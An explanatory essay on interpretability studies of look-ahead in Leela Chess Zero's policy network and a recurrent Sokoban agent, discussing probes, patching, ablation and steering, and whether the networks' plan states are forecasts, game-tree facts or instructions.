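# Look-ahead and plan representations in chess and Sokoban networks: descriptions of the future, instructions, or both

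## The question, the two game-playing networks and the terms needed

Look-ahead in a game means working out moves beyond the next one. Conventional chess programs do this with code, written by programmers, that generates possible continuations and scores them. Some neural networks that learned to play games appear to do something similar internally without such code. While choosing a move, they compute internal states (patterns of numbers, also called activations) that carry information about future moves. Researchers have found these future-directed states in a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and in recurrent networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. What kind of content the states have, if any, is a further, partly philosophical question. A state that concerns a future move might describe the future or direct the network towards it.

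### One puzzle and four candidate contents

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle that illustrates the options. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is to sacrifice the knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving the rook from d4 to h4. A "move" here is one turn by one player (chess players call it a ply), so the rook move is the 3rd move. This sequence is the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

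Before any piece has moved, the numbers that the network computes for the square h4 already carry information that matters to its choice of the knight move. There are at least four things one could take that state to mean:

- **Forecast of own play:** the rook will in fact go to h4 on the 3rd move.
- **Game-tree fact:** after knight to g6 and the pawn's capture, rook to h4 is checkmate. This follows from the position and the rules, whatever anyone goes on to play.
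- **Instruction:** when the time comes, play the rook to h4.
- **Nothing:** the state is one link in a chain of causes that ends in the knight move, and "rook to h4" is only a researcher's label for it.

When the network plays the puzzle out correctly, the forecast is true, the claim about the game tree is true, and the rook goes where the instruction required, so this case can't distinguish the three readings. Cases where something goes wrong can. Suppose White plays the knight move, Black captures, and White then moves some other piece. The forecast was false, but the claim about the game tree is still true because the mate was available. The instruction was not carried out, but that doesn't make it false. Or suppose the position is slightly different, so that Black can escape the check, and the network enters the same internal state and plays the rook to h4 anyway. Then the forecast is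 true and the instruction is carried out, but the claim about the game tree is false.

The research on these networks does not make this four-way division, and its wording tends to shift between the options. Jenner and colleagues write that the chess network represents future *optimal* moves, which sounds like a fact about the game tree. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the main study of a Sokoban network, draws the states as arrows on the board. One of its captions explains an arrow as what the agent "expects" to do and a missing arrow as what it does not "plan" to do. The choice of verb is harmless when the aim is to show that the states exist and matter, but not when asking what would make such a state wrong.

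### Anscombe's list and direction of fit

The standard example for that question is a grocery list. It goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells it as a single list that someone can use either as a shopping list, for what to buy, or as an inventory of what they have bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change the contents of the bag when using it as a shopping list, and correct the list when using it as an inventory.

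An inventory is descriptive, and its *truth condition* is what must be the case for it to be true. A shopping list is directive, and its *satisfaction condition* is what must be brought about for it to be fulfilled. (Millikan uses "satisfaction condition" more widely, for both kinds of content.) Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. A description has to fit the world, whereas the world has to be made to fit a directive.

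The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes a woman who sends her husband to the shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. At the checkout the two lists contain exactly the same items, so they differ in what they are for and not in what is written on them. If the detective's list doesn't match what the husband took, the detective corrects the list, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*. But if the husband comes home with margarine when his list has "butter", he cannot fix the mistake by crossing out "butter".

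Predictions are like the detective's list, and commands are like the husband's. This distinction seems to sort the candidates for h4 neatly: the forecast and the game-tree fact are descriptions with truth conditions, the instruction has a satisfaction condition, and a mere cause has neither.

The test is least clear for states about the future. In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) compares one person who wants rain tomorrow with another who believes it will rain. If the day stays dry, the world has failed to match both states of mind. John Searle, the philosopher who did most to spread the notion of direction of fit, answers that the second person can correct the mismatch by revising the belief, but the first cannot fix a disappointed desire by declaring it mistaken. Kissine accepts that rational people respond to failure this way, but objects that talk of "responsibility" for the mismatch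 remains a metaphor. The same problem arises in chess when a rook never reaches h4, because a forecast that it would and an instruction to move it there fail in the same outward way.

Frost (2012), in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pittsburgh, is harsher and calls direction of fit a hopeless idea. Frost argues that it relies on an intuition that the mind's theoretical and practical activities are symmetrical, when they are not. But Frost keeps Anscombe's underlying contrast between a mistake in judgment and a mistake in performance.

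One way to get past the metaphor is to ask what a representation is for. On Millikan's account, a directive representation has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they produce its satisfaction condition. The truth condition of a descriptive representation is what must hold for the mechanisms that use it to perform their own functions when it guides them in their proper way. She also argues that a single state can describe and direct at once, and calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations. For h4, the question about blame then becomes a question about which later parts of the network use the state and what they do with it.

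### Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores continuations move by move. Jenner and colleagues studied only the *policy network*, the part that turns a position into probabilities for the next move, so any look-ahead they found had to happen inside the network in a single pass. Leela plays well even without search. A bot that uses only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, which is below the best humans and far above most amateurs.

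Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture also used in language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than pieces of text. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which can pass information between any two squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much one square's vector contributes to the update of the other's.

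After the last layer the network scores each possible move from a source square $s$ to a target square $t$:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = a(h_s) \cdot b(h_t)$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final vectors for the two squares, and $a$ and $b$ are small learned networks. Leela then rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. In this formula, the score for the knight move depends only on the final vectors at the knight's starting square and at g6. Information at h4 can therefore raise that score only if some attention head carries it to one of those two squares, directly or in stages.

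The original network also took in a history of past positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without one, because a history would have complicated their experiments. Their version processes each position from scratch in a single pass. After Black captures on g6, the network receives the new position and has to find the rook move again. Nothing remains of the state at h4 from two moves earlier, so it cannot have served as a record that the network consults on the 3rd move.

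Leela's developers trained this version by supervised learning on the output of tree search with an earlier model. So the training signal came from a procedure that looks ahead, although the policy network itself never runs that search.

### Sokoban and the DRC

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The version that Bush and colleagues used has four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 grid with walls. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond has no wall or box. The agent cannot pull boxes.

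Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent because the agent can't pull boxes. To push a box left, the agent must stand on its right. If a box is in a corner, two of the four squares the agent could push from are wall, and a push from either of the other two would be into a wall. The box can never move again, so the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against a long straight wall can slide along the wall but not come away from it. The agent can make such a push early in a level and face the consequences only much later, which is why researchers often use Sokoban to test planning.

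The agent that Bush and colleagues studied is a *DRC* (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned from rewards, by reinforcement learning, over 250 million steps of play. Unlike systems such as DeepMind's MuZero, it is "model-free", meaning that it has no explicit component for simulating what the board will look like after an action. Its core is a stack of three recurrent layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The layers update these numbers with convolutions, operations that combine a square's numbers with those of its immediate neighbours. Researchers can therefore look for information about a square at the corresponding position in this network too.

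The DRC differs from Leela in two ways. It runs three internal steps, or *ticks*, before every action, for a total of nine layer updates, and it keeps its hidden state from one action to the next. If the agent has to stand still for five actions, the network runs fifteen ticks on an unchanged board, and researchers can watch the state develop. A state that concerns a push ten actions away may still be there when it is time for that push. This is impossible in Leela's policy network, and the difference matters for whether "instruction" could be the right description at all.

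### What the methods can and cannot show

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a chosen fact from a network's activations, while leaving the network itself alone. For the DRC, Bush and colleagues chose two facts about each square: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Their simplest probe computes a score for each value $k$,

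$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the 32 numbers at that square in one layer and $w_k$ is a learned vector, and the highest score wins. That is 160 parameters in all, which leaves the probe little room to solve Sokoban by itself. To check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. Jenner and colleagues made a similar check with a copy of Leela whose weights were random. If a probe does far better on the trained network's activations, then the information is there, in an accessible form. Whether the network makes any use of it is another matter.

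A probe's good score also doesn't settle what the representation means. Bush and colleagues took their labels from what the agent went on to do, so their probes were trained to predict the agent's own behaviour. Jenner and colleagues took theirs from the principal variation, but only in puzzles where Leela gives at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in that line. In those puzzles, the winning move is also the one the network will play. A probe that finds "rook to h4" there fits a forecast of the network's play and a fact about the game tree equally well, and it also fits an instruction to play the move.

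**Activation patching** tests whether a network's output depends on a given activation. Jenner and colleagues run the network on the original position and on a "corrupted" one that differs in a single detail, such as an extra pawn. They then rerun the original, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. They measure how much the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall. A fall of 1 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 27%.

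The results depend heavily on how the position is corrupted. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing one or relocating a piece. They kept those that stopped Leela from choosing its original move but hardly affected a much weaker network, reasoning that a change that affects only the stronger network is more likely to involve look-ahead. A large effect shows that the patched activation held information that the output needed and that differed between the two positions. The method can't detect information that is the same in both. A large effect also isn't evidence against the view that the state has no content, because a state that merely caused the knight move would have a large effect too.

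**Ablation** means setting a component to zero and seeing what gets worse. Each attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and Jenner and colleagues zeroed just one, through which the 1st move's target square (g6 in the puzzle) receives information from the 3rd move's target square (h4). Because deleting anything may do some general damage, they compared the result with zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head. Ablation can show that a particular channel from h4 to g6 matters, but not what information passes along it. A weak effect also doesn't prove that a channel is unused, since another may carry the same information.

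**Steering.** Steering puts something in where ablation takes something out. Bush and colleagues reuse the vectors their probes have learned: to make the DRC's state at a square look more like value $k$, they add $w_k$ to the activations there,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent takes the short one by default. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, because the behaviour changes in the specific way one would expect from the probe's labels.

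Steering a network's behaviour by altering a representation does not show that the representation is an instruction, because altering a description can also change behaviour. In the shopping example, altering the husband's list changes what he buys and altering the detective's does not, but only because nobody shops from the detective's list. Someone who checks an inventory of the larder before going out will also buy different things if the inventory has been altered, even though it is a description. Similarly, steering would change the behaviour of a network that chose its next step partly on the basis of forecasts about its later ones.

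## What Leela's chess network encodes about future moves

A network can find a strong chess move in a single pass without any look-ahead. For example, it could learn to recognise the shape of a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, and play it without working out what happens next. Leela's policy network might be a very large collection of such rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence that it also looks ahead, at least in difficult positions. In an interview with Filan (2024) for *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Jenner said that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network. They settled for showing that it represents moves it is likely to make later and uses this information to choose its current move.

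Leela scores a move from the vectors at its starting and target squares, so they also guessed that earlier layers might store information about *future* moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. If so, the information stored at d4 or h4, the squares of the later rook move, should affect the choice of the knight move in the knight-sacrifice puzzle, even though the knight touches neither square.

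### Which puzzles they used

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, the side to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. Lichess also supplies the principal variation, which was at least three moves long in every puzzle they used.

Many of these puzzles can be solved by rules of thumb, so the first filter removed the easy ones using Little Demon 2, a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. A puzzle was removed if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation. In the remaining puzzles, every move the player has to make, including the later ones, is therefore hard for the weak network to find. Lichess also rates its puzzles by how well people do on them, but difficulty for a neural network was more relevant here.

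A second filter kept only puzzles that Leela solves by reaching the 50% threshold on each of the player's moves. In the example, it has to reach the threshold for the knight move in the first position and for the rook move after Black's capture. In the published version of the study, Jenner and colleagues explain that a puzzle has one correct continuation and many incorrect ones, so when Leela fails a puzzle, researchers don't know which line to look for inside the network.

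The last filter required the weak network to give at least 50% probability to the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, so that this reply would be fairly obvious. If Black had two good replies, White's next move, the 3rd, would depend on Black's choice, and there would be no single future move to search for.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers picked the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to improve the later results. But they chose the puzzles to favour look-ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their results can show that look-ahead occurs, but not how often it occurs in ordinary games.

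### Patching one square at a time

The altered positions for activation patching had to spoil the best move for a reason that only shows up further down the line. An enemy pawn attacking g6, for instance, would make the knight sacrifice worse in a way that even a network with no look-ahead could register. Jenner and colleagues required three things of each candidate:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
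- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- The position does not become much better for the player. (Otherwise the old move might lose its place only because, say, the opponent's queen has become free to take.)

Among the candidates that passed, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the altered square is h6, which is between the rook's destination on h4 and Black's king on h8. A pawn there would block the mate but leave the knight move playable.

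They then patched the original run one square and one layer at a time. In the example, patching h6 does the most damage in early layers, as expected, since the two inputs differ only on that square. In late layers, g6 has the most effect, which is also unsurprising because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from g6. In the middle layers, though, the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

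The same pattern holds on average across the whole set of puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% probability to 13%, or from 90% to 58%. Excluding the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves leaves 61 squares. Patching the most important of these in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%, or from 90% to 84%.

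This comparison is demanding because it compares the 3rd move's target square with whichever other square matters most in each puzzle. Some other squares surely matter for ordinary reasons, such as holding a key defender, but even the most important of them matters much less than the target square. Jenner told Filan that this makes it unlikely that the 3rd move's target squares just happen to be important for some heuristic reason.

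Two gaps in the pattern remain unexplained. The squares where future moves start have no comparable effect, so d4 mostly doesn't matter in the example, although h4 does. The square of the opponent's reply, the 2nd move, doesn't stand out either. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the filter selected puzzles where the reply is usually obvious, and because suppressing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's 1st move look any worse. Patching would also miss the reply wherever it is the same in the original and altered positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes can recover the 2nd move's square even though patching it has no clear direct effect.

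### The attention head that links the two squares

Jenner and colleagues separately patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads to find out what carries the information from h4 to the knight move's squares. One head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

They then looked at which squares this head connects. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen about once in 4,096 puzzles. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. This refers to the order of play, since the information moves between squares within a single pass through the network.

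A large attention weight doesn't show that the output depends on it, so the researchers set that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head together had a much smaller effect.

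The 3rd move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the 1st move's target square becomes more important. This shift is also what we would expect if a head in layer 12 carried information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's.

In a large majority of puzzles, however, cutting the link in L12H12 has an effect of less than 1.5, and there the information may travel by other routes or matter less. Cruz found that the head matters most when the opponent captures on the square that the player has just moved to, and more so when checkmate follows. It is also unclear how the head comes to link g6 to h4 rather than to some other square. Leela computes attention weights by adding to the usual comparison between two squares a contribution from a component called smolgen, which takes in the whole board. Jenner and colleagues used the combined weights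 without trying to explain where they came from.

### Heads that follow the moves of the pieces

Sending information about a future rook move back to g6 is useful only if the network has some indication that the move is good, which means detecting that a rook on h4 would give check and that Black couldn't answer it. Jenner and colleagues think another group of heads contributes to this.

Some attention heads in Leela's network have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. In a "knight head", information moves mainly between squares a knight's move apart. The researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting attention patterns in random positions, and found them spread fairly evenly over the layers. Part of the network's input for each square is a list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so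 the network doesn't have to learn this geometry from scratch.

The researchers also saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out. Few puzzles in the set begin with a king move. Pawns capture and advance differently, and different heads seem to handle each. Queens seem to have a handful of heads at most, perhaps because the network can combine the rook and bishop heads.

Rook heads presumably track what the rooks on the board attack now. The hypothesis is that Leela also uses them to track what a rook will attack after a future move. To test this, the researchers cut the information flowing out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, they set to zero, in every rook head, all the weights through which other squares receive information from h4, except the weight that connects h4 to d4, where the rook starts.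 They keep that weight so that the move itself remains available while its consequences are hidden. Squares further along the h-file should then receive no information through these heads about how a rook on h4 would affect them.

The example only illustrates the procedure, because its principal variation ends in checkmate on the 3rd move. For the test, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles whose principal variation continues past the 3rd move, so that there would be further consequences to work out. The cut lowered the log odds of the correct 1st move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Making the same kind of cut in the heads for other piece types, or cutting the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

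This intervention is much cruder than the one on L12H12. For a rook move it removes around 1,800 weights instead of one, which might do general damage, so the controls are important. Applying it to the wrong heads or the wrong square makes little difference, so general damage is a poor explanation. The effect depends on the combination of the future square and the piece that will arrive there.

The experiment doesn't show that these heads are specialized for look-ahead, and they probably do many simpler jobs as well. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads with less clear patterns also contribute to look-ahead.

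### Reading the 3rd move off the activations

Patching and ablation do not show whether the activations specify what the 3rd move is. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe with the same form as L12H12.

An attention head decides how strongly to connect two squares partly by comparing their vectors. The probe makes the same sort of comparison, but its training has a different aim, which is to pick out the square where the 3rd move will land. Let $t_1$ be the target square of the 1st move, which one can read off Leela's output, and let $t_3$ be the target square of the 3rd. After layer $L$, the probe gives each square $y$ on the board the probability

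$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h^L_y)^\top U^\top V\, h^L_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h^L_y$ is the vector of 768 numbers at square $y$. The learned matrix $V$ compresses the vector at the first move's target square to 32 numbers, and $U$ compresses the vector at $y$ to another 32. The probe multiplies the two short lists entry by entry, sums the products and adds a learned constant $c$. The softmax then turns the 64 scores, one per square, into probabilities. The probe is called "bilinear" because the comparison is linear in each vector separately.

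In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, $t_1$ is g6. The probe compares the vector at g6 with the vector at every square on the board, and it is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then finds where the piece comes from:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h^L_y)^\top U'^\top V'\, h^L_{t_3} + c'\right)$$

The second probe starts from h4 and should give its highest score to d4. It receives the true target square during training, but in the test it uses the square the first probe predicted.

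The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy at finding the 3rd move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated all three kinds of test on the same network with 23,601 solved puzzles, and their probe reached 90%.

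The comparison with random weights matters because this probe is large enough that it could learn something about chess on its own. Its first formula alone has about 49,000 learned numbers, against 160 in the simplest Sokoban probe. A random network still passes the board position along in scrambled form, so the probe's 15% accuracy there roughly measures how much it can do with the position alone. The rest of its accuracy on Leela has to come from what training added.

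In the formula, the probe identifies the 3rd move's target square by its relation to g6, the target square of the 1st move. The probe therefore recovers a conditional claim, that if the 1st move goes to g6, the 3rd move lands on h4. Saying that "rook to h4" is written on h4 is a simplification, because the probe doesn't read h4 in isolation.

### Where the effects are weak or absent

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Before filtering, the share was 47%. Sacrifices are probably hard for the weak network, which would explain why filtering raised their share. With so many sacrifices in the set, the averages mostly describe one kind of tactic.

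When Jenner and colleagues split the puzzles by this feature, nearly all the effects were much stronger where the two squares coincide, though most results still pointed the same way in the other 17%. L12H12 is the exception, since removing the link from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's does less damage there than removing the head's 4,095 other weights. The head may function differently in those positions, and patching its output shows that it matters less there.

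Because the knight lands on g6 and the pawn captures it there, an apparent link from the 3rd move to the 1st might really be a link from the 3rd to the 2nd. The researchers checked this in the puzzles where the two squares differ. Cutting the link from the 3rd move's target square to the 2nd move's had even less effect than cutting the link to the 1st move's, so the effect probably comes from the 1st move's square.

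Some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. Jenner told Filan that the team had looked at some of these by hand and could often explain why, but that readers needn't find this convincing. He called the missing effects one of the big reasons for scepticism. When there is an effect, it is often large, with a move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to 10% or less after a very small intervention.

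All of these experiments follow only the correct line of play. The researchers therefore use the term "look-ahead" rather than "search", which would require the network to compare several lines. They don't describe the algorithm that produces their results, and whole squares and heads are fairly coarse units for finding it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses finer units, breaking a newer Leela network, BT4, into many separately interpretable features.

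### How the results bear on the four readings

Jenner and colleagues make a good case that, in many difficult puzzles, Leela's activations carry information about the third move and that its choice of the first move depends on that information. They don't ask whether the information is a description of the future, an instruction, or both, so the following is an interpretation of their results.

One can still defend the "no content" reading, but not by treating "rook to h4" as an arbitrary label for one link in a causal chain. The square that matters changes from puzzle to puzzle, but it is the one where the 3rd move lands, and the heads that matter depend on which piece makes the move. Someone who denies that the state has content can accept all of this, but then has to argue that such systematic correlation, together with causal influence, isn't enough for a state to mean something.

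If these representations are descriptions, they could describe the game tree or forecast Leela's own play. The paper refers to optimal moves, but Jenner spoke to Filan of moves that the network is likely to make, which suggests a forecast. The probe can't distinguish the two, since they coincide in puzzles that Leela solves. The piece-movement heads slightly favor the game tree, because what a rook on h4 would attack depends on the position and the rules, whether or not Leela ever plays the rook there. But this is weak evidence, since a system that forecast its own rook move might also need to work out the consequences of that move.

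A more deflationary possibility is that Leela learned a pattern that spans several moves: a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the king is stuck on h8, a rook can reach h4 and nothing can get in the way. The network would then need to bring information from h4 to g6, but it could do so without stepping through the moves in any general way. Cruz concedes that experiments of this kind can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, the same head and the same families of heads turn up across thousands of different positions, which suggests that at least some of the mechanism is general rather than a collection of separate patterns.

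This dispute may matter less than it seems for the question about content. "A rook could give mate from h4 after the exchange on g6" is a fact about the game tree whether a network gets it by stepping through the moves or by recognising a pattern. The forecast and the instruction are harder to fit to pattern recognition, because a network that only registers features that make the sacrifice strong need not represent what it will do, or should do, on the third move.

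Whether the state works more like a description or an instruction depends on the network's algorithm, which hasn't been identified. Jenner sketched two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might take each possible first move and use good follow-ups to evaluate it. In the first case, "rook to h4" acts as a goal that the knight move is chosen to serve, while in the second it is evidence about how good the knight move is. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

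One result from the published version favours description, at least in part. Besides its move probabilities, the network outputs probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, and both outputs draw on the same 15 layers. When Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation experiments and measured the estimated chance of winning, they found broadly the same pattern. Interfering with L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it lowers those of the correct move. (Another head, L14H3, also turned out to be very important for this output.)

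An estimate that White is winning describes the position and can be true or false. An available mate on h4 is a reason to raise that estimate, but a bare instruction to move the rook there would not be, unless later layers also treated the instruction as a sign that the rook will arrive and do some good. So at least one use of the information looks descriptive, although the same information also helps to select a move.

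A more direct test would put a different future move into the activations and see whether Leela changes its first move to match. The team has not managed this, including by adding vectors from the probe. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often harms the network's play, but that random changes to the activations can do similar harm. The causal evidence from the chess network therefore consists of cases where removing or corrupting information lowers the probability of the right move.

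## How a recurrent Sokoban network forms and follows a plan

Researchers have written a different future move into the DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, and the network followed it. Attempts to do this in Leela failed. Researchers have also worked out much of how the DRC builds up information about future pushes and turns it into actions.

The results come from two networks that different groups trained separately, though Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both projects. Both networks use the same version of the DRC and learned from the same public collection of levels. Bush and colleagues' network receives the 8×8 board as a code for what each square contains, and it trained for 250 million steps. The network from the research organisation FAR.AI receives a 10×10 image in which each square is one coloured pixel and the outer squares are always wall, and it trained for 2 billion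 steps. A finding about one network need not hold for the other.

### Better play with more time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game or search procedure. They judged planning by behaviour, including whether the network played better when it had more time. To test this, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept updating its hidden state. The pause improved the DRC's results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without convolutions did not benefit.

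Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar gain in the FAR.AI network, whose success rate rose by 4.7% when it paused for six extra steps. In the levels it solves only with the pause, skipping the pause leads it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. This earns an immediate reward but can make the rest of the puzzle impossible.

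The agent also makes pauses of its own. It sometimes walks in a loop, back to where it started, without touching a box. Every step costs a small penalty, so the loop looks like a waste. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They suspected that the loops give the network time to compute, and several tests support this:

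- Six forced steps of standing still removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They trained new versions of the network with a "stand still" action that cost less than moving. The cheaper this action was, the more the agent used it in place of walking, while the total time it spent on loops and standing still stayed about the same.

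These tests show that the network uses the extra time, but not what for. A network that relied on a good set of rules of thumb might also need a few extra ticks to reach an answer.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban network would store its plans square by square. They therefore probed each square separately for the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, however far in the future those moves are. If the agent will push one box right off a square and later push another down off the same square, the push probe should output "right" until the first push and then "down" until the second.

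For most squares the correct answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes with F1, which combines two proportions. For the answer "left", $P$ is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of true "left" squares that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five possible answers, so each direction counts as much as "never". A perfect probe scores 1.

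| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The content of a single square carries almost no information about the future, so the comparison with the raw board is a little unfair. But the gap remains large when the probes also receive the eight surrounding squares. The raw-board scores then rise to 0.46 and 0.52, while the scores for the network's activations rise only slightly, to between 0.88 and 0.95. So the network has computed far more than the probes can get from a square and its surroundings on the raw board, and it stores most of the result at the square itself.

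The researchers also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a timed list of actions such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The plan is more like a set of arrows on a map than a timetable. "Plan" is the researchers' word for the arrows taken together, and it doesn't settle whether they are forecasts, instructions or both. In any case, each arrow is about what happens to the next box pushed off its square, whenever that push occurs.

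The FAR.AI network looks much further ahead than Leela's 3rd move. On hard levels, a similar probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

### The plan grows while the agent stands still

To see what the network does with extra time, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels. They read the arrows after each of the 15 ticks and found that they became steadily better at predicting what the agent went on to do. Since the board had not changed, the improvement came from the network's own computation.

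When the researchers drew the arrows tick by tick, they saw chains growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they met. Some early chains later disappeared. In one level, the network replaced a short route, which would have pushed a box into a corridor and blocked the agent's way, with a longer one. In other levels, the network first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one of them to a different target.

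These examples were selected, but a further experiment tests backward growth more systematically. Bush and colleagues built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and another pair side by side at its entrance. Pushing the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor and loses the level. If the network has to extend a path back from the far end before it can avoid this mistake, it should need more time for longer corridors, and it did. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long and three extra steps when it was 14 squares long.

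The FAR.AI network's natural pauses, when the agent moves in loops, are consistent with this. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside these loops with steps at the same point in other levels. The F1 score of the box arrows was lower at the start of a loop (51% against 68%), and it rose faster during one, by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60. The network's plan therefore tends to be worse when a loop starts and to improve faster during the loop.

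When Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with boxes and targets but no agent, it still produced routes between them, although in some cases the routes later vanished. No box will ever move in such a level, so if the arrows are forecasts of the network's own play, they are false there. This is only weak evidence against the forecast reading, because the network was not trained on such levels and any mechanism can misfire on unfamiliar inputs. The result does suggest that boxes and targets are enough to make the network start forming routes.

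### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues used probe vectors to steer the agent, or a box, from a short route onto a long one. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route, for each layer the researchers altered.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
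| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The trained vectors clearly do better than the random ones. But for the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets, so some sets must have worked quite often. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for box routes in the third, where random vectors almost never worked.

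Much of the effect came from the "never" vectors that closed the short route. When the researchers left these out and only added an arrow pointing along the long route, the intervention succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own movements.

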